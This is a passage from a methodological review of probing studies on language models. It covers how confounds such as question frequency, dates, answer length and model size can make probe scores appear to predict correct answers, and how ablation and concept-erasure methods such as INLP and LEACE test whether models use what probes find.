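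Frequency may also be more than a confound here. A high causality score means that editing the representation changes the answer, so training on a fact may improve the answer by improving the representation. An ordinary decodability score doesn't measure whether the representation affects the answer.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers often use Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often something appears in it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong correlation between Wikipedia popularity and counts from OLMo's training text, which supports this choice.

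Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted questions into three groups by their subjects' page views. Llama 3 answered 5% of questions correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. A correctness probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the subject is familiar. To expose this, Cheang and colleagues divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject. They blocked the model's attention to the subject and measured how much its output changed. The error "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", for example, depends on the strong association between Obama and Chicago.

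Existing methods for detecting wrong answers had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that depended little on the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that depended strongly on it, like the one about Obama. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. Some of the resemblance between strongly dependent errors and correct answers comes from how they sorted the errors, because an error counted as strongly dependent only if its dependence on the subject exceeded the average for correct answers.

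Dates can also make readable facts and right answers go together. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that mix easy questions about the period before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. A probe can then predict correctness by detecting "2025" in the question. The study added questions about obscure pre-cutoff facts, which the model still gets wrong, and tested its correctness probe only on pre-cutoff questions.

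### Cues in the question or the proposed answer

False statements often look different from true ones. If the model represents a negated conclusion as implausible and the probe can detect this, the model and the probe may both classify the conclusion correctly without comparing it with its premises.

Villuri and colleagues tested whether their probe needed the real logical argument by running the model on the conclusion alone, and again with premises taken from another argument. If the probe needed the real argument, its AUC should have fallen to about 0.5 in both cases. Instead, it was 0.817 without premises and 0.828 with the wrong ones, compared with 0.962 with the right ones. More than two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was therefore available from the conclusion alone.

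Without premises, the probe's score depended heavily on the type of false conclusion. It scored 0.933 on negated conclusions but only 0.592 on role swaps, which use the same words but exchange who does what. With premises, it scored 0.915 on role swaps. A correlation that holds on role swaps is much better evidence than one that appears only on negations. In the maze task, a probe that had only the proposed endpoint scored exactly 0.500.

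A probe can also use a question's topic to predict whether the model will answer correctly. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes more mistakes on history questions. A probe that only recognises history questions would predict failure on one about Lincoln even if the model knew the answer.

One check is to train a baseline classifier on features of the prompt, such as its year, domain, length and keywords, and count only how much the hidden states improve on it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this throughout. But a baseline covers only the cues someone thought to include. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026), probes estimated language learners' proficiency from their essays.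 On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the probes beat a baseline built on essay, sentence and word length by 0.141 on average. When the test essays came from a collection the probes had not seen, the difference shrank to 0.043. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think the probes had learned cues such as topic, language and type of task, which the baseline didn't include.

### Another model as the baseline

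An alternative to listing cues is to give the same prompts to a different model and train the same kind of probe on its hidden states. Whatever that probe achieves doesn't require access to the first model.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this baseline to study when Llama-3.3-70B asks for clarification instead of answering. A probe on the model's hidden states just before it responded to each of 100 prompts predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. A probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B, a far smaller model that had written none of the responses, reached 0.72, presumably because the small model also encoded that some prompts were ambiguous. Jalal-Kamali notes that the gap may partly reflect the larger model's more detailed encoding of the same prompts, so not all of it can be attributed to information private to that model.

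This baseline suits correctness probes better than content probes. If another model also encodes that the dog is left of the cat, that is no reason to doubt that the first model encodes it.

Other models can often predict whether a model's answers are correct as well as the model itself can. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right. When the researchers hid the answers, which made knowing the right answer less useful, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own success.

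A good score from a probe on another model's states can also hide a real signal in a model's own states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size. Pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed also predicts fairly well whether Llama will. Across all the questions, probes on a model's own states had little or no advantage over probes on another model's states.

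Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own states now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On maths, they had no advantage.

The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret because, on these questions, anything a probe has learned about the *other* model's success makes its predictions worse, which lowers the baseline score. But this can happen only if hidden states contain information specific to one model's success, so the result is still evidence that such information exists.

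### An answer already chosen

When a model reasons in writing, it often states a conclusion well before the line marked as the final answer, so a probe can easily pick up an answer the model has already chosen.

Kirin's earlier work had this problem. Kirin used hidden states from the text before the final-answer line and called the result "strictly pre-answer", but an audit of 1,557 answers then found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. For maths problems, Kirin had also cut the text where the correct number first appeared, so where the text ended depended on whether the model had found the answer.

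In the new test, Kirin used software to detect stated answers and chose the cut without looking at which answers were right. This removes stated answers, but a model could still have reached an answer without writing it.

For the spatial questions, one might check whether a probe for the true object also gives "table" when the model wrongly answers "table". If it does, the probe may be following the model's choice. But the result would look the same if the model had encoded the scene wrongly and answered from that encoding. Probing hidden states from before the question helps to separate these two explanations.

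### Labels that partly measure style

If the marking that produces the correctness labels favours answers of a certain length or format, a probe that detects length or format will appear to detect correctness.

Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves, and first graded the answers by their overlap with keywords from the right one. Probes on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.856 in a transfer test, compared with 0.870 for a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness.

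When two stronger language models graded the answers, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4B model, the visible features now scored 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not improve the score. The tested models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so wrong answers were easy to recognise by their form. Even before the answer began, four measures of the problem's difficulty predicted correctness better than every probe on the hidden states.

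The hidden states may still have contained information about correctness. Villuri and colleagues argue that the experiment couldn't reveal it, because the visible text already explained the probes' success.

ROUGE, a common way of marking answers by how many words they share with a reference, has a similar weakness. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold for being marked correct, whether or not they were right. Several methods for detecting wrong answers also gave scores that correlated strongly with length, so they could appear to detect wrong answers by detecting long ones.

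A limit on answer length can also make readable facts and right answers go together. When Kirin let the model write at most 224 tokens on a set of maths problems, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could read were correct. So many of the "wrong" answers under the 224-token limit were probably unfinished.

A simple check is to score the probe separately on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for its detector of ungrounded answers and found AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length bands. The longest band ran from 174 to 854 characters, a range wide enough that length could still matter within it. The AUROC was 0.865 on the longest tenth of answers, though that group contained only 31 answers.

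### A causal account of probe scores

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, described the problem in terms of causal paths. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid, with text that showed the grid only before and after each program ran. They then probed the model for the robot's intermediate states.

The rules of this world affect the probe's accuracy by three paths: through the text that trained the language model, through the labels that train the probe, and through the labels that test it. Only the first has anything to do with what the model learned. To isolate it, Jin and Rinard kept the model as it was but trained and tested the probe again with labels from altered rules, under which, for example, "turn right" makes the robot turn left. Write acc(*A*, *B*) for the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from rules *A* and the probe's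 labels come from rules *B*. The measured effect is

acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*, *M*′)

where *M* is the original set of rules and *M*′ the altered one. If this is positive, the model's learned representations contributed to the score, provided that the altered rules are no harder to probe:

acc(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*) and acc(*M*, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*′, *M*)

Jin and Rinard met both conditions by exchanging the meanings of three actions, which makes the two worlds equally difficult.

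The ordinary scores were misleading. An MLP probe was about 48% accurate on the states after program lengths that occurred in training and about 52% accurate on the others. But the measured effect of what the model had learned was about 12 points for the first group and 4 points for the second.

In this account, the probe's design is a moderator, meaning that it can strengthen or weaken the effect but isn't part of what produces it. The choice of altered rules matters more. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only left and right turns, the effect fell to around zero because the new labels were too similar to the old ones. Exchanging "left" and "right" would be equally useless as a baseline for the spatial probe, since a linear probe could reverse its sign. It is hard to say what the altered rules would be for many properties of ordinary language, such as parts of speech.

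### What adjusting for a confound cannot do

Jin and Rinard's method shows whether the model learned something, but it doesn't use the model's answers. To explain a correlation between readable facts and right answers, a researcher still has to adjust for whatever affects both the hidden state and the answer. This adjustment can go wrong in two ways.

Adjustment may not remove all of the confounding. In the worked example above, suppose the researcher can't observe difficulty and sorts the questions by length instead, which labels 80% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones correctly. The questions labelled easy are then four-fifths easy and one-fifth hard, and those labelled hard are the reverse. The correlation is still about −0.35 among the questions labelled easy and −0.27 among those labelled hard, even though the representation has no effect. Page views and counts of how often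 words appear together are also imperfect measures of frequency, so a correlation that remains after adjusting for them may still be due to frequency.

The opposite mistake is to adjust for something that the representation causes. Suppose a poor representation of the scene makes the model less confident, and lower confidence leads to wrong answers. Confidence is then a mediator. If representation quality correlates at 0.6 with confidence, confidence correlates at 0.5 with success, and there is no other link, representation quality will correlate with success at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Adjusting for confidence reduces this correlation to zero, even though the model uses the representation every time.

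Adjusting for how often a fact appears in the training text avoids this problem, because that frequency is set before the representation forms. But if frequency explains nearly all the differences in representation quality, adjusting for it leaves little variation for detecting an effect.

The model's own success rate is a riskier measure of difficulty. A model may keep failing on a question because it represents the scene badly, and adjusting for its success rate would then remove the effect being studied. Comparing attempts at the same question has the same drawback for a probe applied before the model starts to answer. The hidden state is identical in every attempt, so the AUROC within questions has to be 0.5 even if every answer depends on that state. Bulut's result is therefore good evidence that the early probe didn't detect how an attempt was going, but it doesn't show that the model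 didn't use its encoding of the problem. For the spatial questions, the number of objects in the scene or another model's accuracy would be a safer measure of difficulty, since neither depends on how this model represents the scene.

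## Comparing models, sizes and stages of training

If two models answer the same questions, question difficulty can't explain why one does better. Many studies therefore compare models instead of questions. They measure one probe score and one accuracy for each model, then check whether models with higher probe scores are also more accurate. But models differ in size, training data and family, and each of these can raise both the probe score and the accuracy.

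### One probe score and one accuracy per model

For the spatial questions, a researcher would train the same kind of probe on every model, choose each model's layer by the same rule, and average each probe's scores over the same new questions. Every model would then answer those questions under the same prompt, and the researcher would correlate average probe score with accuracy across models.

The sample size is the number of models. Asking each model 5,000 questions instead of 500 makes both of its averages more precise but does not increase the sample size. If the correlation across 25 independent models is 0.80, Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.91.

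Public models are rarely independent, though, because models from one family usually share an architecture and much of their training text. If 25 models from five families were only as informative as five independent models, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99. The real uncertainty is between these two cases.

Model size is the most obvious common cause of higher probe scores and higher accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe's scores rise with both size and training. Accuracy often does too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models on questions about characters with mistaken beliefs. It tried to predict accuracy from the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and whether developers had tuned the model to follow instructions. Only the number of parameters was a significant predictor, and a tenfold increase went with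 about eight percentage points more accuracy. Probe scores for almost anything that larger models represent better would therefore tend to correlate with accuracy on false beliefs across these models.

The ranking of models by probe score can also depend on the test data. When Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested their probes on essays from the collections used in training, the middle layers of larger models gave the best results. On other collections, the best model changed irregularly from layer to layer.

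### Holding size fixed

A partial correlation measures how strongly two quantities are still related after a straight line has removed what a third quantity predicts about each. Take these invented correlations across a set of models:

- probe score and accuracy: 0.80
- probe score and the logarithm of size: 0.85
- accuracy and the logarithm of size: 0.90

With size held fixed, the correlation between probe score and accuracy is

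*r* = (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.90) / √[(1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.90²)] = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, so it accounts for nearly all of the 0.80.

The partial correlation of 0.15 is sensitive to small errors in the three correlations used to calculate it. If accuracy and size correlated at 0.94 instead of 0.90, it would be about zero. If they correlated at 0.85, it would be 0.28. Even with 25 independent models, the 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.52.

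Models may use the representation even when the partial correlation is low. Larger models may answer better partly because they represent the facts better, and holding size fixed can hide this effect, just as adjusting for training frequency can. A high partial correlation can also mislead, because two models of the same size may have been trained very differently.

### Agreement across models without agreement across questions

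Suppose three models give these (invented) results:

| Model | Probe correct | Answer correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Across the models, probe score and accuracy correlate perfectly. But within each model, the last column is the product of the other two (0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42), as expected if probe errors and wrong answers were independent. Knowing that the probe failed on a question would not help predict whether the model failed on it.

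A correlation that holds within every model can also disappear across models. Questions with smaller probe errors might have larger answer margins in every model, but if some models strongly favour one answer, such as YES, they would score near 50% however good their probes were.

The choice of models determines which explanations remain:

| Models compared | Held fixed | Still different |
|---|---|---|
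| Many public models | Test questions | Size, family, training data and methods |
| Public models of one size | Test questions, approximate size | Family, training data and methods |
| Checkpoints of one model | Architecture and size | Amount of training, sometimes the kind of data |
| Variants trained alike except for one change | Starting model, data, number of steps | The change and its side effects, random variation between training runs |

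### Twenty-five models and 67 grammar datasets

Li and Kim compared 25 public models from five families, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained a mass-mean probe on each model's final layer, using grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They tested the probes on 67 datasets, each about one kind of grammatical contrast. The probe for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets, while the probe for Qwen3-14B succeeded on 94.0%.

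Model size was the best predictor of this success rate. In a second experiment, which trained each probe on a single dataset, size explained 59.0% of the variation between models for probes applied at the end of the sentence (a correlation of about 0.77).

In all 25 models, probes succeeded at the word where the sentence becomes ungrammatical and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word just before the error, which served as a control. Greater size therefore didn't raise scores where there was no error yet to detect. This counts against the explanation that larger models have wider hidden states, which might help any probe.

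The probes might also have detected improbable sentences instead of ungrammatical ones. To check, Li and Kim reversed the usual relationship by training new probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. The accuracy of a probe that relied on probability should have dropped to chance, but the largest average fall in any model was 3.2 points, and accuracy rose in some models. Nearly all the probes that had succeeded with ordinary training sentences still succeeded, except in the smallest models.

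These controls are good evidence that the probes detect something close to grammaticality, but not that it affects the models' behaviour. Li and Kim compared the probes with the models' own probabilities at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. The probe did up to 13.4 points worse in some models and up to 6.9 points better in others. Its relative performance tended to improve with model size (correlation 0.79).

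On some datasets the probe did better in nearly every model, while on others the probabilities did. Noise alone wouldn't produce such a consistent pattern across models. Averaging over all 67 datasets would hide this pattern, and both averages could rise with model size even though each measure kept failing on different kinds of error.

### Parse trees as predictors of grammar

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) had directly tested whether probe scores predict accuracy on the same 67 datasets, using 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. Their probes recovered a sentence's parse tree, whose links show which words depend on which. For each model, they compared the share of links recovered correctly with how often the model gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

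None of their three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. They conclude that recovering syntax with a linear probe "does not at all predict" performance, but the comparison across models can't support so strong a claim. The reported fit for their main probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.57, and it would be wider if it accounted for some models belonging to the same family.

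They also trained a control probe to measure the general quality of the hidden states. It predicted how far apart two words were in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one vector whatever its context. They used only pairs with the same part of speech, so that the probe couldn't do well by detecting grammar. This probe still significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a single significant correlation between a syntax probe and one kind of grammatical error is weak evidence that syntax is responsible. Two of the syntax probes predicted accuracy on pronoun agreement, even with the control probe added to the analysis, but they didn't succeed on any of the other 12 grammatical phenomena.

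The comparisons within models are stronger evidence against a relationship. For four difficult datasets, Agarwal and colleagues identified the link in the tree that seemed most relevant to choosing the grammatical sentence. On three of them, the probe and most models were both right or both wrong on 40% to 60% of pairs. Chance would give 50% if either were right half the time. They also compared whole-tree scores between the pairs a model got right and those it got wrong. Only eight of the 67 datasets had significantly higher scores for the first group in at least five models.

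These results don't conflict with Li and Kim's, because a model could recover most of a sentence's syntax tree and still fail to detect that the verb has the wrong ending.

### Seven models of about the same size

Comparing models of similar size avoids the need for a partial correlation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models of seven or eight billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Linear probes were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70%.

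Across the seven models, these two sets of scores correlate at about 0.45. The 95% interval runs from −0.45 to 0.90, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a very strong positive one.

Yuchi and colleagues report a strong correlation when they average the probes from the first three layers instead, even though those probes are much less accurate. They suggest that information has to be available early for later layers to use it. This is plausible, but with only seven models and about 30 layers to choose from, a strong correlation in some layers could easily arise by chance.

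Differences in accuracy also partly reflected a preference for one answer position. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the right answer in the prompt's worked example, and it switched positions when the researchers swapped the example's numbers. Its accuracy was 50.8%, while its probe reached 98.4%.

### Checkpoints of one model

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training. Comparing checkpoints keeps the architecture and size fixed, but training tends to improve everything at once, and any two scores that rise steadily will correlate at close to 1. Correlating the scores' changes from one checkpoint to the next is more informative, because a shared upward trend alone can't make their larger changes happen at the same time.

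The training data may also change between checkpoints. Mao and colleagues studied OLMo-2-7B, whose developers switched late in training from mostly web text to a curated mixture with more task-focused data. Checkpoints from before and after the switch therefore differ in the kind of data used as well as the amount of training.

Checkpoints with the same accuracy can also differ in how much they improve with further training. Two of the OLMo checkpoints each got 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems right. After the same further training to reward right answers, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. A probe score that differed between these checkpoints would look unrelated to accuracy, even if it reflected something that later helped the model learn.

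Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested whether a correctness probe trained on one checkpoint still works on later ones. Their probe is a small network that reads hidden states from every layer while the model processes a question. They trained it on the OLMo3-7B checkpoint from step 200,000. Its average AUROC across six benchmarks was 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one. The probe may have learned to detect question difficulty, which probably changes little during training.

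A further test separated the ranking of questions from the model's overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues damaged the checkpoint from step 800,000 by adding random noise to its weights, then applied a probe trained on the undamaged version:

| | Undamaged | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average score | 49.8% | 45.9% | 29.2% |
| Average score predicted by the probe | 51.6% | 50.4% | 45.6% |
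| Probe's AUROC | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.760 |

With more noise, the actual score fell by about 21 points, but the probe predicted a fall of only six. The probe still ranked questions almost as well as before. A probe can therefore help predict which questions a model will get right and still be a poor guide to how well different versions of the model perform relative to each other.

### Variants that differ in their training

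Training several variants from the same starting model gives researchers the most control. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of seven models. One was trained only to give the right answer, and the other was also trained to make the comparison easier for a probe to read at a late layer. Accuracy averaged 91.6% without the added objective and 94.8% with it, and six of the seven models improved.

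Testing each model before and after fine-tuning gives better evidence than a correlation across existing models. But the best probes were already at least 93.5% accurate before fine-tuning, so there was little room to make the models' internal comparison easier to decode. Training on the probe's objective also changes weights that the model uses for other computations, and these changes may have improved the answers. Yuchi and colleagues note that they didn't edit the representations while the models were answering.

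In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied an added objective in more detail. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, to produce a series of hidden states before answering and to take those states back as input in place of words. The added objective pushes the states to match the model's encoding of the relevant part of the image. Researchers often take a closer match, measured by cosine similarity, as a sign that the states are better.

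Zhang and colleagues trained five variants on the same data for 2,500 steps and tested them on 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in images. They also trained linear probes to predict the right answer's letter in two places, the state from which the model produces its answer and the last of the supervised states that it takes back as input:

| Variant | Cosine similarity | Accuracy | Probe at answering state | Probe at supervised state |
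|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | 69.1% | 32.5% |
| Noise added during training | 0.556 | 71.7% | 66.0% | 41.9% |
| Matching objective removed partway | 0.464 | 69.6% | 64.9% | 33.0% |
| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 48.7% | 34.6% |

The last two variants match a wider region of the image first and then the relevant part. Their states had the highest cosine similarity, but their answers were the least accurate.

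With only five variants, the intervals are wide:

| Correlation with accuracy | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | −0.94 | −0.996 to −0.34 |
| Probe at answering state | +0.98 | 0.72 to 0.999 |
| Probe at supervised state | +0.20 | −0.83 to 0.92 |

Zhang and colleagues give a narrower interval for cosine similarity, from −0.99 to −0.61. But their resampling varies only each variant's accuracy on the 191 questions, so the interval doesn't account for how the relationship might differ in another set of variants.

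Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow, because the five variants form two clusters. Without the two multi-stage variants, the correlation with accuracy is 0.01 for the probe at the answering state and +0.73 for cosine similarity. Three variants are too few to trust either number, but the original correlations clearly depend on the gap between the clusters. Zhang and colleagues found that removing any single variant left the probe's correlation at about 0.97 or higher, but this check can't detect the problem because at least one multi-stage variant always remains.

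The study still shows that a closer match doesn't guarantee better answers. The two-stage variant had 40% higher cosine similarity than the baseline, but its accuracy was 13 points lower, and it also did worse on two other benchmarks. Showing that closer matches generally lead to worse answers would require testing many more variants, with several training runs of each.

### Is the correlation of 0.98 trivial?

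A correlation of 0.98 may not be surprising, since a better model might be expected to have both better probes and better answers. Zhang and colleagues reply that cosine similarity, measured on the same hidden states, gives the opposite ranking. They add that the probe at the supervised state doesn't track accuracy, and that at the answering state, probes trained on random labels do much worse than those trained on the real labels.

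The first reply is mistaken about the states. Cosine similarity measures the supervised states, while the correlation of 0.98 comes from the answering state.

The second reply depends on the probe at the supervised state having something to detect. The right answer was A on 71 of the 191 questions, so always guessing A would score 37%. Only one variant's probe beat this, by about five percentage points. Scores so close to guessing would be unlikely to correlate with accuracy whether or not the objection is right.

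The random labels show that the probe isn't just memorising. But they don't rule out the more serious possibility that a probe at the answering state only picks up the letter the model has already chosen. In all five variants, the probe was one to eight points less accurate than the model, as one would expect if the probe was recovering the model's answers imperfectly.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a partial correlation, controlling for the score of a probe on the question's text. It was 0.93, but because there were only five variants, the 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.999. A better test would be conditional probing, with the model's logits for the four answer letters as the baseline.

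Zhang and colleagues' most useful evidence comes from replacing the supervised states with zeros, adding noise to them, or swapping in the states from another question while the model runs. Accuracy never changed by more than about four points (eight questions), and the largest change was an improvement. The variants' answers therefore depend little on what these states contain, which would explain how training could improve the match without improving the answers. Zhang and colleagues infer that the matching objective affects accuracy mainly by changing weights that the rest of the model also uses. The multi-stage variants also processed more of these states before answering, which could explain some of their lower accuracy.

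## Removing the representation to see whether answers suffer

Even if a correlation survives every control, the model's answers may not depend on what the probe found. Ablation tests this by removing the fact from the hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the answers get worse. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by replacing whole hidden states with zeros, but most studies try to remove one fact and leave everything else unchanged. This is hard, and many disputed results come from edits that removed too little or too much.

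### Removing one direction

For the spatial questions, the simplest version goes like this:

1. Train a linear probe for the fact, and scale its weights so that they form a vector *w* of length 1.
2. Run the model on a new question, and stop at the probe's layer.
3. Subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along *w*: *h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*.
4. Run the remaining layers on *h*′ and record the answer margin.
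5. Do the same with random directions, and also on unrelated text, to measure general damage.

If *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the probe's reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edit therefore subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from *h*, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe's reading is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

A reading of zero is neutral only if the two classes lie on either side of it. Suppose the readings are 5 for "left" and 3 for "right". Setting them to 0 then makes every description look like an extreme case of "right". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such edits on a common scale:

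λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Here *v* is the value after the edit, *m* is the midpoint between the two classes, and Δ is the other class's value minus this one's. An untouched state has λ = 1, a neutral one has λ = 0, and one that looks like the other class has λ = −1. In the example, setting the reading to 0 gives λ = −4 for "left" and +4 for "right", so the edit amplifies the fact in half of the descriptions. Setting the reading to 4, the midpoint, would remove the fact.

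Random directions are also a weak control if the hidden states hardly vary along them. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) therefore added random directions along which the hidden states varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Jiang also found that in one model the hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along an unmatched random one, so deleting the probe's direction could hardly have affected anything.

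### The fact can survive the edit

Suppose the hidden state contains the fact *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the edited states works perfectly. The model's answers get worse if its later layers use the first number, but don't change if they use the second.

Jiang, who gives this example, found the same pattern in small networks trained to track a running state, such as how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited states. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

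Jiang is right that a small drop in the model's accuracy doesn't show whether the model needed the fact. Jiang concludes the same about a large drop, but a drop well beyond the one from deleting matched random directions does show that the answers depend on the deleted direction. It doesn't show that the model would fail without the fact, because other copies of the fact remain.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), deals with the copies by training a probe, removing its direction, and repeating this on what is left until no linear probe beats guessing. When Jiang used INLP on two small pretrained models, they lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, but they lost under 3% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. Deleting a single direction from one of these models had lowered its accuracy by 0.02%. However, the property Jiang erased was the correct answer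 to the task, so some of the loss under INLP may come from deleting an answer the model had already worked out.

### Removing no more than necessary

INLP can also remove far too much. Recall the hidden state (±1 + *s*/2, *s*), where ±1 is the fact and *s* is the description's length relative to the average. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −½). These are the results of removing the fact in different ways:

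| Edit | What remains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (*s*/2 ± 0.2, *s* ± 0.4) | Part of the fact survives |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | Fact and length both gone |
| Removing the difference between class means | (0, *s*) | Fact gone, length kept in one number |
| LEACE | (*s*/2, *s*) | Only the fact gone |

*LEACE* (2023) introduced the method in the last row, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average hidden state is the same for every class. (This concerns the probe's average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that some linear scores can still have an AUROC different from 0.5.) Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least. For a fact with two values, it amounts to

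*h*′ = *h* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. The fraction measures the fact after correcting for anything that interferes with it, such as length. The edit then subtracts that amount along δ, the mass-mean direction.

Even when the class averages are equal, the hidden state can still encode the fact nonlinearly. Suppose one number in it is 3 or −3 equally often for "left", and 1 or −1 equally often for "right". Both classes average zero, so a linear probe detects no difference, but the number's absolute value still distinguishes them. A model's feed-forward blocks are nonlinear, so they could use it.

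*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that information about an image's background survived an attempt to remove it from DINOv2, a vision model. After LEACE was applied at layer 9, a newly trained linear probe for the background had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. The model was still training while the edits were in place and could adapt to them, so the effect may be weaker in a model that stays fixed.

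*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method for erasing traces of a concept that nonlinear probes can detect. After it removed gender from short biographies, three kinds of nonlinear probe scored within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the score from always guessing the more common gender. But a different probe might still detect gender, and *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information.

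### Models encode things their task doesn't need

Before ablation became common, researchers often took a high probe score as a sign that the model relied on the probed property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by making a property useless for the task. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the decision.

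Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors were learned from scratch, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was again about the same whether or not tense varied in training.

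Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected its presence well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the task. Models with smaller hidden states encoded it less well, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant information.

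These experiments show that a probe can succeed on a property the task doesn't require, but they don't test what any particular model uses. Large language models learn to predict all kinds of text, and almost any property of a sentence helps predict some of it.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which properties BERT uses. They used INLP to remove six grammatical properties, one at a time, from its last hidden states, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

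| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
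| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (*p* = 0.871).

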